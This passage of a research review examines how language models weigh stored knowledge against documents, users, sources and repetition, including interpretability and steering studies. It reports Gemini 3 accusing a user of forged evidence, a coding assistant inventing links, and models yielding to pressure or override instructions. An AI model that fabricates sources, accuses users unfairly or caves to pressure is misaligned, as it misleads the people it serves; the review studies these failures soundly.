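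Different definitions of a changing fact probably explain much of the disagreement between *MuLan* and *DYNAMICQA*. *MuLan* chose relations that can have different answers at different times. *DYNAMICQA* relied on edit counts, but an edit may only correct a mistake or replace a name with a synonym. Of its 2,495 changing facts, 1,369 had an edit count of only two, one more than the static facts, and some concerned things that don't change, such as who directed a film. *MuLan* is therefore the better guide to facts that really change, but its result doesn't hold for every model. Dey and colleagues also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and changing facts were clearly easier only for the middle one, with almost no difference for the other two. They consider it an open question whether documents reliably resolve such conflicts.

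### Models that mark against the answer key

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate matches the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models would still grade by the reference when they disagreed with it.

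They took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake. For example, one altered reference gives the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A grader that follows the reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". The table shows results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements. Random guessing would score 50%.

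| Grader | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted answers matching the false reference | Rejected answers contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B (reasoning) | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to models relying too much on stored knowledge, but the last two columns show that this reliance took different forms. GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to match both the reference and its own knowledge, so it rejected nearly every answer. The small Qwen reasoning model usually accepted answers that matched either one. Qwen-2.5-72B mostly accepted the true answer, regardless of the reference.

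The graders understood the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the grader's own mistaken answer. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. In the *Jungle Book* case, the grader wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect and that the answer was Shere Khan. With plausible false references, the same step-by-step prompt reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. Models trained to reason did much better than comparable ones without that training, and GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The problem may therefore already be mainly limited to older and smaller graders.

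These references were false, so the graders did not reject any correct updates. But if a reference recorded a recent change, a grader with old training data would face the same conflict and might mark an up-to-date answer as wrong. On FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change, graders followed the false reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. This agrees with *MuLan* and is reassuring, because fast-changing facts are roughly where a model should be most willing to defer to a reference.

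### Refusing to believe the date

The best-known recent case of a model rejecting a correct update concerned the date. On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what year it was. Gemini insisted that it was 2024. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that it accused him of tricking it with fake images and engineered search results. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that its training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date and apologised once Karpathy switched on its search tool, so it had rejected evidence from a user but not the results of its own search.

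Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar arguments, including some over who held political office. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how a newsletter writer asked the model to edit a piece about real events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning called the events a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. A later post on a Google developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a coding assistant that invented links for claims about a war, then explained that it thought 2026 was still in the future. Gemini's chat site gave the same user current links, perhaps because it had searched for them.

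Bovens and Hartmann's model of source reliability helps explain Gemini's accusations. Suppose a language model thinks there is a 1% chance that the year is 2025, a 90% chance that the user is perfectly reliable, and a 10% chance that the user's claims are random. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing "it is 2025" raises the probability that the year is 2025 to 16% and lowers the probability that the user is reliable to 15%. The language model would then think that any screenshot from the same user is probably forged. If it had started with a 50% chance that the year was 2025, the same remark would have raised that to 95% and left its trust in the user unchanged.

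So the mistake is mainly in the 1%. The current date can't be earlier than the end of a model's training data, and people use models long after that. Before anyone tells it the date, a model with data up to 2024 should expect that the year is 2025 or later.

### Hoaxes and news

Models should not simply be made less suspicious, because they are often not suspicious enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after it had written about them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports an error that a little more suspicion might have prevented.

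Surprise is a good warning that a claim is false when the claim concerns the period the training data covers. If a sitting president had died before the cutoff, a model would almost certainly have learned of it. If the chance of that is 99%, having no memory of the death divides the odds that it happened by 100. For a death after the cutoff, the model would have no memory whether or not it happened, so the missing memory should not change the odds. The death is still unlikely, because presidents rarely die in office, but the model has to judge the report by its source and by whether other outlets carry it.

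A model can't separate correct updates from false ones by applying the same level of suspicion to every source. Imagine 100 surprising reports from a news agency, 95 of them true, and 100 from a rumour account, 5 of them true. A model that believes every report makes 5 errors on the first set and 95 on the second, while a model that believes none makes 95 and 5. A model that believes a random half of each set makes 50 errors on each, on average. All three make 100 errors in total, so changing the level of suspicion only moves errors from one source to the other. A model that believed the agency and disbelieved the rumour account would make 10 errors, 5 on each set.

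## What makes a false document convincing?

A model can tell a news agency from a rumour account only by what it reads, such as the wording, the name of the source or agreement with other pages. Under the odds rule, each of these features should count in a page's favour only to the extent that it is more common on true pages than on false ones. Several of the features that sway models are no more common on true pages, often because a liar can easily add them.

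### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the effect of a text by how far it shifts the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. The persuasion score of a text c on a question q is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Here p(a | q) is the probability of answer a averaged over the texts that might accompany the question. The score is 0 if the text changes nothing and rises as the probabilities move further from that average. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score of those texts:

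$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Suppose a library closes at either five or three, and a model is equally likely to be shown a page giving either time. If the library is well known, the model might give five a probability of 90% after reading "five" and 70% after reading "three", an average of 80%. With natural logarithms, the "five" page scores 0.037 and the "three" page 0.028, so the susceptibility is 0.032. If the model has no information about the library, it might give 90% to whichever time it reads. Both pages then score 0.37, so the susceptibility is also 0.37, about eleven times as high as for the well-known library.

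In this example, the page that confirmed the model's answer had a higher persuasion score than the page that contradicted it, although each moved the probability by ten points. So a high score doesn't mean that a text misled the model, or even that the model moved toward what the text claimed. Du and colleagues compared texts whose answer the model repeated with texts that left its answer unchanged. The first group scored significantly higher on 59% of topics for open questions, but on only 34% for yes-or-no questions.

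The tests covered six Pythia models and 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. Half of the names were real, and GPT-4 invented the rest. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, answers were significantly less susceptible for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The odds rule justifies this pattern, because a model has good reason to be more confident about facts that appeared often in training.

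Assertive wording is not a good reason to believe a claim, since anyone can write "definitely". Starting a claim with that word raised its persuasion score on most topics when the questions were yes-or-no, but on few topics when they were open-ended. Du and colleagues suspect that the model associates "definitely" with "yes", in which case much of the effect isn't persuasion. The models tested were also small and older, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

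### Coherence, plausibility and detail

A false document is more convincing when it is coherent and plausible. The models that Xie and colleagues tested resisted crude substitutions but followed fluent passages, and GPT-4o resisted a dose ten times too high but accepted one 50% too high. This behavior is partly reasonable, because a model should demand more evidence for a claim it already considers unlikely, and a passage that puts the Washington Monument in London shows signs of tampering. But the absence of such signs is weak evidence that a passage is true, since a language model can write a coherent passage for any answer.

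Added detail can also make a false claim more convincing. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions along with claims about the answer. Some claims just named an answer, and others worked it into a sentence about the situation in the question. On common-sense questions, knowing the answer beforehand multiplied a model's odds of ending up right by 25.7 when the claims just named an answer, but by 13.7 when they added context. On arithmetic problems, the figure fell from 14.7 to 12.0. GPT-4o had written the longer claims for both right and wrong answers, so the added context was no evidence for either, and the models should have ignored it.

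### Relevance and references

However, adding information to a passage doesn't always make it more convincing. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and recorded which side its answer took. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it. If a passage is paired with ten opposing passages, in both orders, and the model sides with it 14 times out of 20, its win rate is 70%. The LLaMA-2 version of the test had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, and the researchers also tested four other models, including GPT-4.

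They then had a Claude model edit the passages that argued for "yes", and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Starting a passage with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised its win rate substantially. Adding many keywords from the question also helped. Adding scientific references or further information, or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone, had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate.

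Relevance is a sensible way to choose which pages to read, but here both passages already addressed the question. A false page can state its topic as easily as a true one, so stating it should not change a passage's chance of winning. It is harder to criticize the edit that added a sentence making the passage's position obvious. That edit also raised the passage's win rate, perhaps because the model had been unsure which side the passage took.

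Wan and colleagues conclude that models neglect the signs of quality that people value. This may be less of a fault than it sounds, because the added references came from a model asked to make the text look better sourced, and a reader who can't open a reference learns little from it. Real references on real pages might deserve more weight. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the test can't show whether the models moved further from the truth. The passages lacked web addresses and dates, which a careful reader might check first.

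Asking a model what it finds convincing can't replace measuring win rates. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate single passages from 1 to 5, the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates.

Single features matter less on pages that search engines actually return. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, which pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 passages, most of them from Google and Bing. Two models judged each claim true, false or undecided, with and without a passage. The researchers measured how far each passage moved the probabilities of these answers toward the passage's own position, then correlated that shift with the passage's features. Length, hedging, references to outside sources and similarity to the claim all correlated weakly with the shift.

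This contradicts Wan and colleagues less than it seems to. A search engine has already selected its top results for relevance, so they differ less from one another in relevance than an edited passage does from its original. Real pages also combine many features, and a correlation can't isolate the effect of one feature as an edit can. Still, a large effect in an edited passage may explain little of what happens in ordinary use.

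A passage's source predicted its influence better than most of its features did. Both models were more likely to follow a passage refuting a claim if it came from a fact-checking site. They may have done so without recognizing the source. Hagström and colleagues note that fact-checkers write assertively and address the claim directly, often with several arguments. The claims also came from fact-checking sites, so some of these passages were written about the exact claim being tested.

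DRUID also shows how constructed documents distort results. On a scale from −3 to 3, passages supporting a claim moved Llama 3.1 8B toward their position by an average of 1.65 in ConflictQA, a set made by Xie and colleagues, but by only 0.39 in DRUID. Passages refuting a claim pushed the model slightly away from their position in ConflictQA (−0.22) but toward it in DRUID (1.28). Conflicts are rarer in DRUID, but about a quarter of its passages that clearly supported or refuted a claim still contradicted Llama's verdict, mostly because Llama had judged the claim false and the passage supported it.

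### The name of the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the stated source while keeping the text the same, which none of the tests above did. They showed 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations from the NeoQA dataset, so the models had no stored answers. The two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. Each was labelled with an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a named individual or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. A model's preference for a source is the change in the probability it gives to that source's answer when the labels are added. For example, if a model gives a table's answer a probability of 50% without labels and 58% with them, its preference is 8 points.

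The models largely agreed on a ranking, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source was more credible, the answers usually matched these preferences, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they were significantly reversed.

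A civil registry is probably more reliable than a stranger's account about someone's nationality, so the odds rule can justify some preference for it. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the models' ranking of sources is correct. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and an expert may know more than a newspaper. A label is also just more text, and anyone can label a false page as a registry. The fictional agencies had no track record for a model to judge, so the test measures assumptions about types of source.

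### The source's track record

A track record is better evidence than a label because the model can estimate reliability from it directly. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models use track records. In each scenario, two sources give conflicting reports. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports and four of the other's. The researchers asked, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which report the model supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

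If nothing else favors either answer, the odds rule gives 7 to 1 for the better source's answer. Eight reports are a small sample, but the odds are still 4 to 1 after the standard correction of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. A model that chooses the more likely answer should therefore always choose the better source's answer, and swapping the records should reverse every choice, an effect of 100 points. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

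| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All seven models could nearly always identify the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol consistently acted on it. GPT-5.4 and the two Qwen models almost completely ignored it. Some models were also influenced by the order of the reports in the prompt, which isn't evidence. Of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B favored the later report by 43.7 points, while InternVL3.5-14B favored the earlier one by 39.4 points. Order made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol, which responded strongly to when the reported events had happened, as it should when a situation can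 change.

The models that ignored the records may still have understood them. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts of each scenario in plain prose at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B across all 500 scenarios. It reached 64.4 points when the prompt listed the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records under any of these prompts, although it usually identified the better record. Testing whether a model can recognize a reliable source therefore doesn't show that the model will rely on it.

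The scenarios were easier than the web in one respect, because they stated how many of a source's earlier claims had proved true, and web pages usually don't. A model that ignores this record when it is in the prompt is unlikely to do better when it has to work out the record itself.

### Copies and majorities

Agreement between sources should count only to the extent that the sources are independent, so copies should add nothing. Experiments on agreement often show a model the same claim in several passages, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is responding to the number of sources or to the repetition. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by giving models one table from a government agency and a conflicting claim from social media, then measuring how much different ways of reinforcing the social media claim shifted the models' preferences.

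| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

If the two accounts were independent, the top and bottom rows should match, because both describe two sources making the same claim, and the middle row should be zero. Instead, showing the table twice had nearly the same effect with or without a second source. In both cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim. When two accounts were named above a single table, the models still sided with the government. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the preference for government over social media was only 3.4 points, while repetition shifted it by 33.2 points.

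Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training reduced the effect further in Gemma-3-4B. The result also casts some doubt on earlier findings that models follow the majority. For instance, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages supporting the same false answer, so it may have deferred to them partly because it read the claim twice.

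Newer models can do better when they know where each report comes from. Zhang and colleagues added support for one answer in stages. They repeated a report, then had another speaker relay it, and finally gave that second speaker a separate piece of evidence. Each column shows the change from one stage, in percentage points.

| Model | Same report repeated | Relayed by another speaker | Backed by separate evidence |
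|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Under the odds rule, the first two columns should be zero and the third should show an increase. GPT-5.4 comes closest, although it had made almost no use of the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol, which had used the records perfectly, apparently became less likely to accept a claim when the prompt repeated it. That might protect it from spam, but repetition isn't evidence for or against a claim. For Claude, repetition and relaying together added 27 points, as much as separate evidence did.

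Much of the contrast with Schuster and colleagues' results probably comes from the material. Schuster and colleagues showed models a table twice with no explanation, while the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues described how each report reached the speaker. The models also differed, and Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities with no step-by-step reasoning. Web pages seldom explain where their claims come from, so a model that receives two copies of an article from a search engine is in a situation closer to the repeated-table experiment.

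### Repetition across a conversation

A user who repeats a claim over several messages adds no new evidence for it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Earth is Flat because…* that most early work on misinformation tested only a single message. They collected factual questions that models could answer correctly, paired them with persuasive misinformation, and tried to change the models' answers over several turns.

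Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, extended the approach to six models and to questions on general facts, medicine and social bias. An earlier version, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), describes 28 combinations of appeal and persuasive strategy. It counts a change of belief only if the model still gives the new answer when asked the original question again, which guards against counting a reply that was merely polite. Even then, a new answer that depends on the earlier messages shows that they swayed the model, not that it lost its stored knowledge, because a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights.

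Pressure can change a model's answer even without evidence. In one conversation in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it after the user made the dispute about trust between them. Under the odds rule, such an appeal would have no weight, since the user could make it for any claim. But the model may only have been playing along, and one conversation can't show how often this happens.

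Each message in these conversations may add a new argument, repeat the claim, apply social pressure or put more text between the original question and the answer. Of these, only a new argument can deserve some weight. To separate these influences, *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares four pressure cues spread across a conversation with the same four concentrated near the end. Both versions mention the false answer equally often and leave the same distance between the last cue and the final question. Another comparison replaces the social pressure with a bare assertion. The comparisons measure how long a model keeps a false answer it has already adopted, not how often repetition makes it adopt one.

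The study also found that Llama gave fewer false answers when the prompt presented the claim as an unverified quotation. That response is sensible, because quoting a claim without vouching for it is weaker evidence than asserting it.

### Users against documents

A false claim can reach a model from the user or from a document. Li and colleagues compared the two sources in their tests of 27 models, attributing claims to one, the other or both. They calculated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a right answer, then divided the user's figure by the document's. Documents had more influence, giving a ratio below 1, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The ratio averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, so the preference for documents was common but usually mild.

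In one comparison, models kept a right answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it, but only 31% when a document did. The source mattered less for right corrections, which models accepted 87% of the time from a user and 90% from a document. Most of the models were poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, whichever source they came from. Depending on the question set and the source, 67% to 96% of models accepted at least half of the right corrections but kept fewer than half of their right answers against wrong claims.

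The preference for documents seems to come largely from the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 after that training. Li and colleagues suggest that the training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. Efforts to stop assistants from agreeing with everything a user says could have a similar effect.

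Whether documents deserve the extra trust depends on who wrote them. A user describing their own symptoms is usually a better source than a web page, but on drug doses a medical reference should outweigh most users. In these tests, claims from users and documents differed only in attribution, which mattered less as the wording improved. When a claim included details from the question, the average ratio rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on arithmetic, so the models hardly distinguished between a user and a document.

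Other attributions make a larger difference. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) presented the same falsehood in several ways. Models almost never adopted it when it appeared as their own earlier output. They adopted it more often when it was presented as an academic consensus retrieved by a search, and most often when an instruction told them to override what they knew. A real academic consensus would be strong evidence, so the models were right to respond to that description if they had reason to believe it. The instruction gave them no evidence, so they were probably obeying it more than believing the falsehood.

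## What happens inside the model during a conflict?

A model that repeats a false claim may still have the right answer stored without using it. Researchers can't tell from its replies alone, but they can sometimes find out by examining the computation that produced them. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, they can record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

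### From the question to the answer

The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The running total is the token's internal state. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, so a head working at the end of a question can read from a name near the beginning. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and can act as a store of facts. Each layer therefore updates a token's state by simple addition:

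$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} + \text{output of the heads} + \text{output of the feed-forward layer}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the state of the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Only the gaps between logits matter. If the logits for Warsaw and London are z_W and z_L, then

$$\frac{P(\text{Warsaw})}{P(\text{London})} = e^{\,z_W - z_L}$$

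A lead of one logit makes Warsaw 2.7 times as likely as London, and a lead of three makes it about 20 times as likely.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads. They set the output of a few layers at a time to zero, or blocked the last token's attention to a particular word, and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

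Their results suggest that early feed-forward layers first add information to the state at each word, so that the state at "Poland" holds facts about Poland. Attention heads then move the relation ("capital of") and the country from the question to the last token, where the answer will appear. In the middle and later layers, heads at that token read from the false opening statement, copying the supplied answer from "London" and retrieving the stored one from "Poland". The false statement therefore helps the model recall the right answer, because it names the country. When the model answered from memory, blocking "London" raised the probability of the stored answer, while blocking "Poland" in the same statement lowered it.

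Some attention heads hold part of the knowledge. Lv, Chen and colleagues found a head in the smallest GPT-2 that turns country names into capital cities and is inactive on other tasks (*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). The choice between the model's stored answer and the one supplied by the document comes late. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the intermediate state after every layer in models from several families, and the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

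Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one statement with the right capital and one with a wrong capital. The model gave its stored answer 97.6% of the time, but copied it from the statement that agreed with it instead of retrieving it from memory. This may partly explain why a single agreeing passage made the chatbots tested by Xie and colleagues so much harder to correct, though those models were far larger.

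### Memory heads and context heads

Because the final state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head contributes to the gap between two logits. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They found some heads that consistently favored the stored capital, which they called memory heads, and others that consistently favored the supplied one, which they called in-context heads.

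Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7, which reversed its contribution. Across 62,992 pairings of countries and wrong capitals, the model then gave the supplied answer 88% of the time and the stored answer 4% of the time. Pushing the model toward its stored answer was harder. They caution that this head probably has other functions and that the mechanism may not generalize well. The head promoted geographical words in particular, so it may have little to do with memory for other subjects.

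Jin and colleagues obtained larger effects in both directions by removing several heads at once. On average across eight models, removing context heads raised the use of stored capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of supplied capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. On this account, the two groups of heads have opposing effects on the model's answer during a conflict, and a developer could control which source the model uses by switching one group off.

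### Heads that switch roles

That account was based only on prompts with a single false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) also tested full passages that argued for the false answer. They first used single-sentence prompts to find the four heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, whose removal most raised the probability of the supplied answer, which makes them memory heads by the earlier definition. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a full passage. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed.

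| Head removed | One sentence: supplied answer | One sentence: stored answer | Full passage: supplied answer | Full passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads switched roles when the model received a full passage. Removing them then made the model more likely to give its stored answer, so they had been promoting the passage's answer. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both stored knowledge and information from the passage, and that which kind they promote depends on what earlier layers pass to them.

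This would also explain why removing more heads can raise the probability of the stored answer by less. With a full passage, Gemma gave its stored answer a probability of 0.03. Ten heads each raised this probability when removed alone. Removing the one with the largest effect raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing all ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues reproduce the effect in a two-layer network that can do two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying whatever followed a phrase the last time it appeared. The Poland prompt sets both tasks at once. Let C₁ and C₂ be how strongly the second layer's head attends to "London" and "Poland", and let C₃ and C₄ be how strongly it then writes the copied word or the recalled fact. The network gives the stored answer if

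$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

With C₁ = 2 and the others at 1, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 2.7, so the answer is London. Raising C₄ to 3, as might happen for a fact that appeared often in training, makes the right side 8.2 and the answer Warsaw. The second layer's head both copies from the context and recalls the fact. If someone removes the first layer's head, the second can no longer copy and only recalls the fact. If they also remove the second head because it looked like a context head in the intact network, the recall is lost too.

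Li and colleagues' remedy is to run the model twice. The first run records the chosen heads' normal outputs, and the second adds or subtracts scaled copies of them. Averaged over six subjects, this raised Gemma's accuracy against full false passages from 0.2% to 73.4%, while a single-run version reached 52.7%. The heads were chosen using only four examples about capitals, but intervening on them also worked for athletes' sports and book authors. However, the stored answer was always right in this test, so any push toward memory counted as an improvement. The method has a separate setting that pushes models toward the document, and the researchers had to decide which setting to use.

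### One direction for both sources

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, control the choice without picking out any heads. They take questions that a model answers correctly alone but wrongly after reading a false passage. At one layer, they average the internal state at the end of the prompt, once for the question alone and once for the passage with the question. The difference between the averages is a direction **v**, and steering means adding a multiple of it to the state **h**:

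$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with passage}}$$

A positive α should favor the stored answer and a negative one the passage.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) had already looked for a single control of this kind in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They compared prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions, one to follow the context and one to follow prior knowledge. Their comparison isolates the instruction about which source to use, whereas Lou and colleagues' comparison also varies whether the model has a passage.

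Lou and colleagues tested both methods on NQ-Swap, which pairs real search questions with passages whose answers researchers have replaced. The table shows how often each model gave only the stored answer when steered toward memory and only the supplied answer when steered toward the passage.

| Model | Stored: unsteered | Stored: Minder and colleagues | Stored: Lou and colleagues | Supplied: unsteered | Supplied: Minder and colleagues | Supplied: Lou and colleagues |
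|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

Both methods had the intended effect on every model, and the newer direction had a larger effect on each. It also worked on some other kinds of conflict without adjustment. The Llama direction raised the share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, Li and colleagues' collection, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, which uses altered facts about people and products.

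It's less clear that the direction represents conflict. Lou and colleagues built other directions by replacing the false passage with an irrelevant one, and these still produced 48% to 82% of the gain in stored answers, depending on the dataset. Much of the effect may therefore come from making the model behave as if it had no passage. Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions the models had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to 81% to 98% when they were steered toward memory, and to 86% to 92% when they were steered toward the passage.

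Some answers did not change at any strength. After a passage that placed George V Coast in Africa, a model kept answering Africa when asked which continent the coast belongs to, although its stored answer was Antarctica. In other cases, it named both answers or shifted to a third. Asked when the American military last drafted anyone, it shifted toward 1975 instead of 1973.

Lou and colleagues also report gains on harder tasks, such as answering from retrieved pages or long conversations. Their largest gain for Llama, from 62% to 82%, came on a test that scores answers as correct when they follow deliberately false passages. In one successful example, the model changed its answer for the winner of the 2018 World Cup from France to Germany. On CRAG, whose web passages can be outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose from 23.7% to 25.8%. The examples from these tasks list positive values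 of α as moving answers toward the passage, which is the opposite of the stated convention. This makes it harder to be sure that the same control carried over to these tasks.

Even a perfect control of this kind would change only how much a model relies on retrieved passages overall, because a fixed α shifts every answer in the same direction, whether the passage comes from a medical reference or a hoax site.

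### Swapping the date

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether today's date, as given in the prompt, affects a model's answer. The large models they tested had switched almost perfectly between old and current recommendations if the prompt stated when the old one lapsed. For up to 20 such cases per model, they took a prompt where the document was still valid and copied the model's internal state at the point where today's date appears. They then inserted that state into an otherwise identical prompt where the document was out of date.

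The swap moved the preference between the two answers toward the old recommendation by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B, multiplying its odds by about ten billion and 2,500 respectively. Swapping the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits, and replacing a state with itself did not change it.

The size of these shifts is less informative than it looks, because the researchers made the swap at the first layer, where the model's state at a date is little more than the date itself. The swap was therefore close to retyping the date in the prompt. Retyping the date moved the preference by almost exactly the same amounts, 23.07 and 7.78 logits.

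The effect became visible at the last token only in later layers. In Llama, it grew from 1.21 logits at layer 31 to 5.86 at layer 39, or 75% of the total. Attention heads contributed most of the effect early on, but the same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. In Llama's layer 39, they accounted for 39% of the effect on outdated documents, 36% on date comparisons and 35% on number thresholds. The models seem to have used a general ability to compare quantities, with no sign of a separate mechanism for detecting outdated documents.

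### Does the model register that the document is wrong?

Researchers can change a few numbers inside a model and bring back a stored answer that a false document had overridden. This is the best evidence that the stored answer survives, but it doesn't show that the model has detected a problem, because both answers may be available without anything in the network marking one as wrong.

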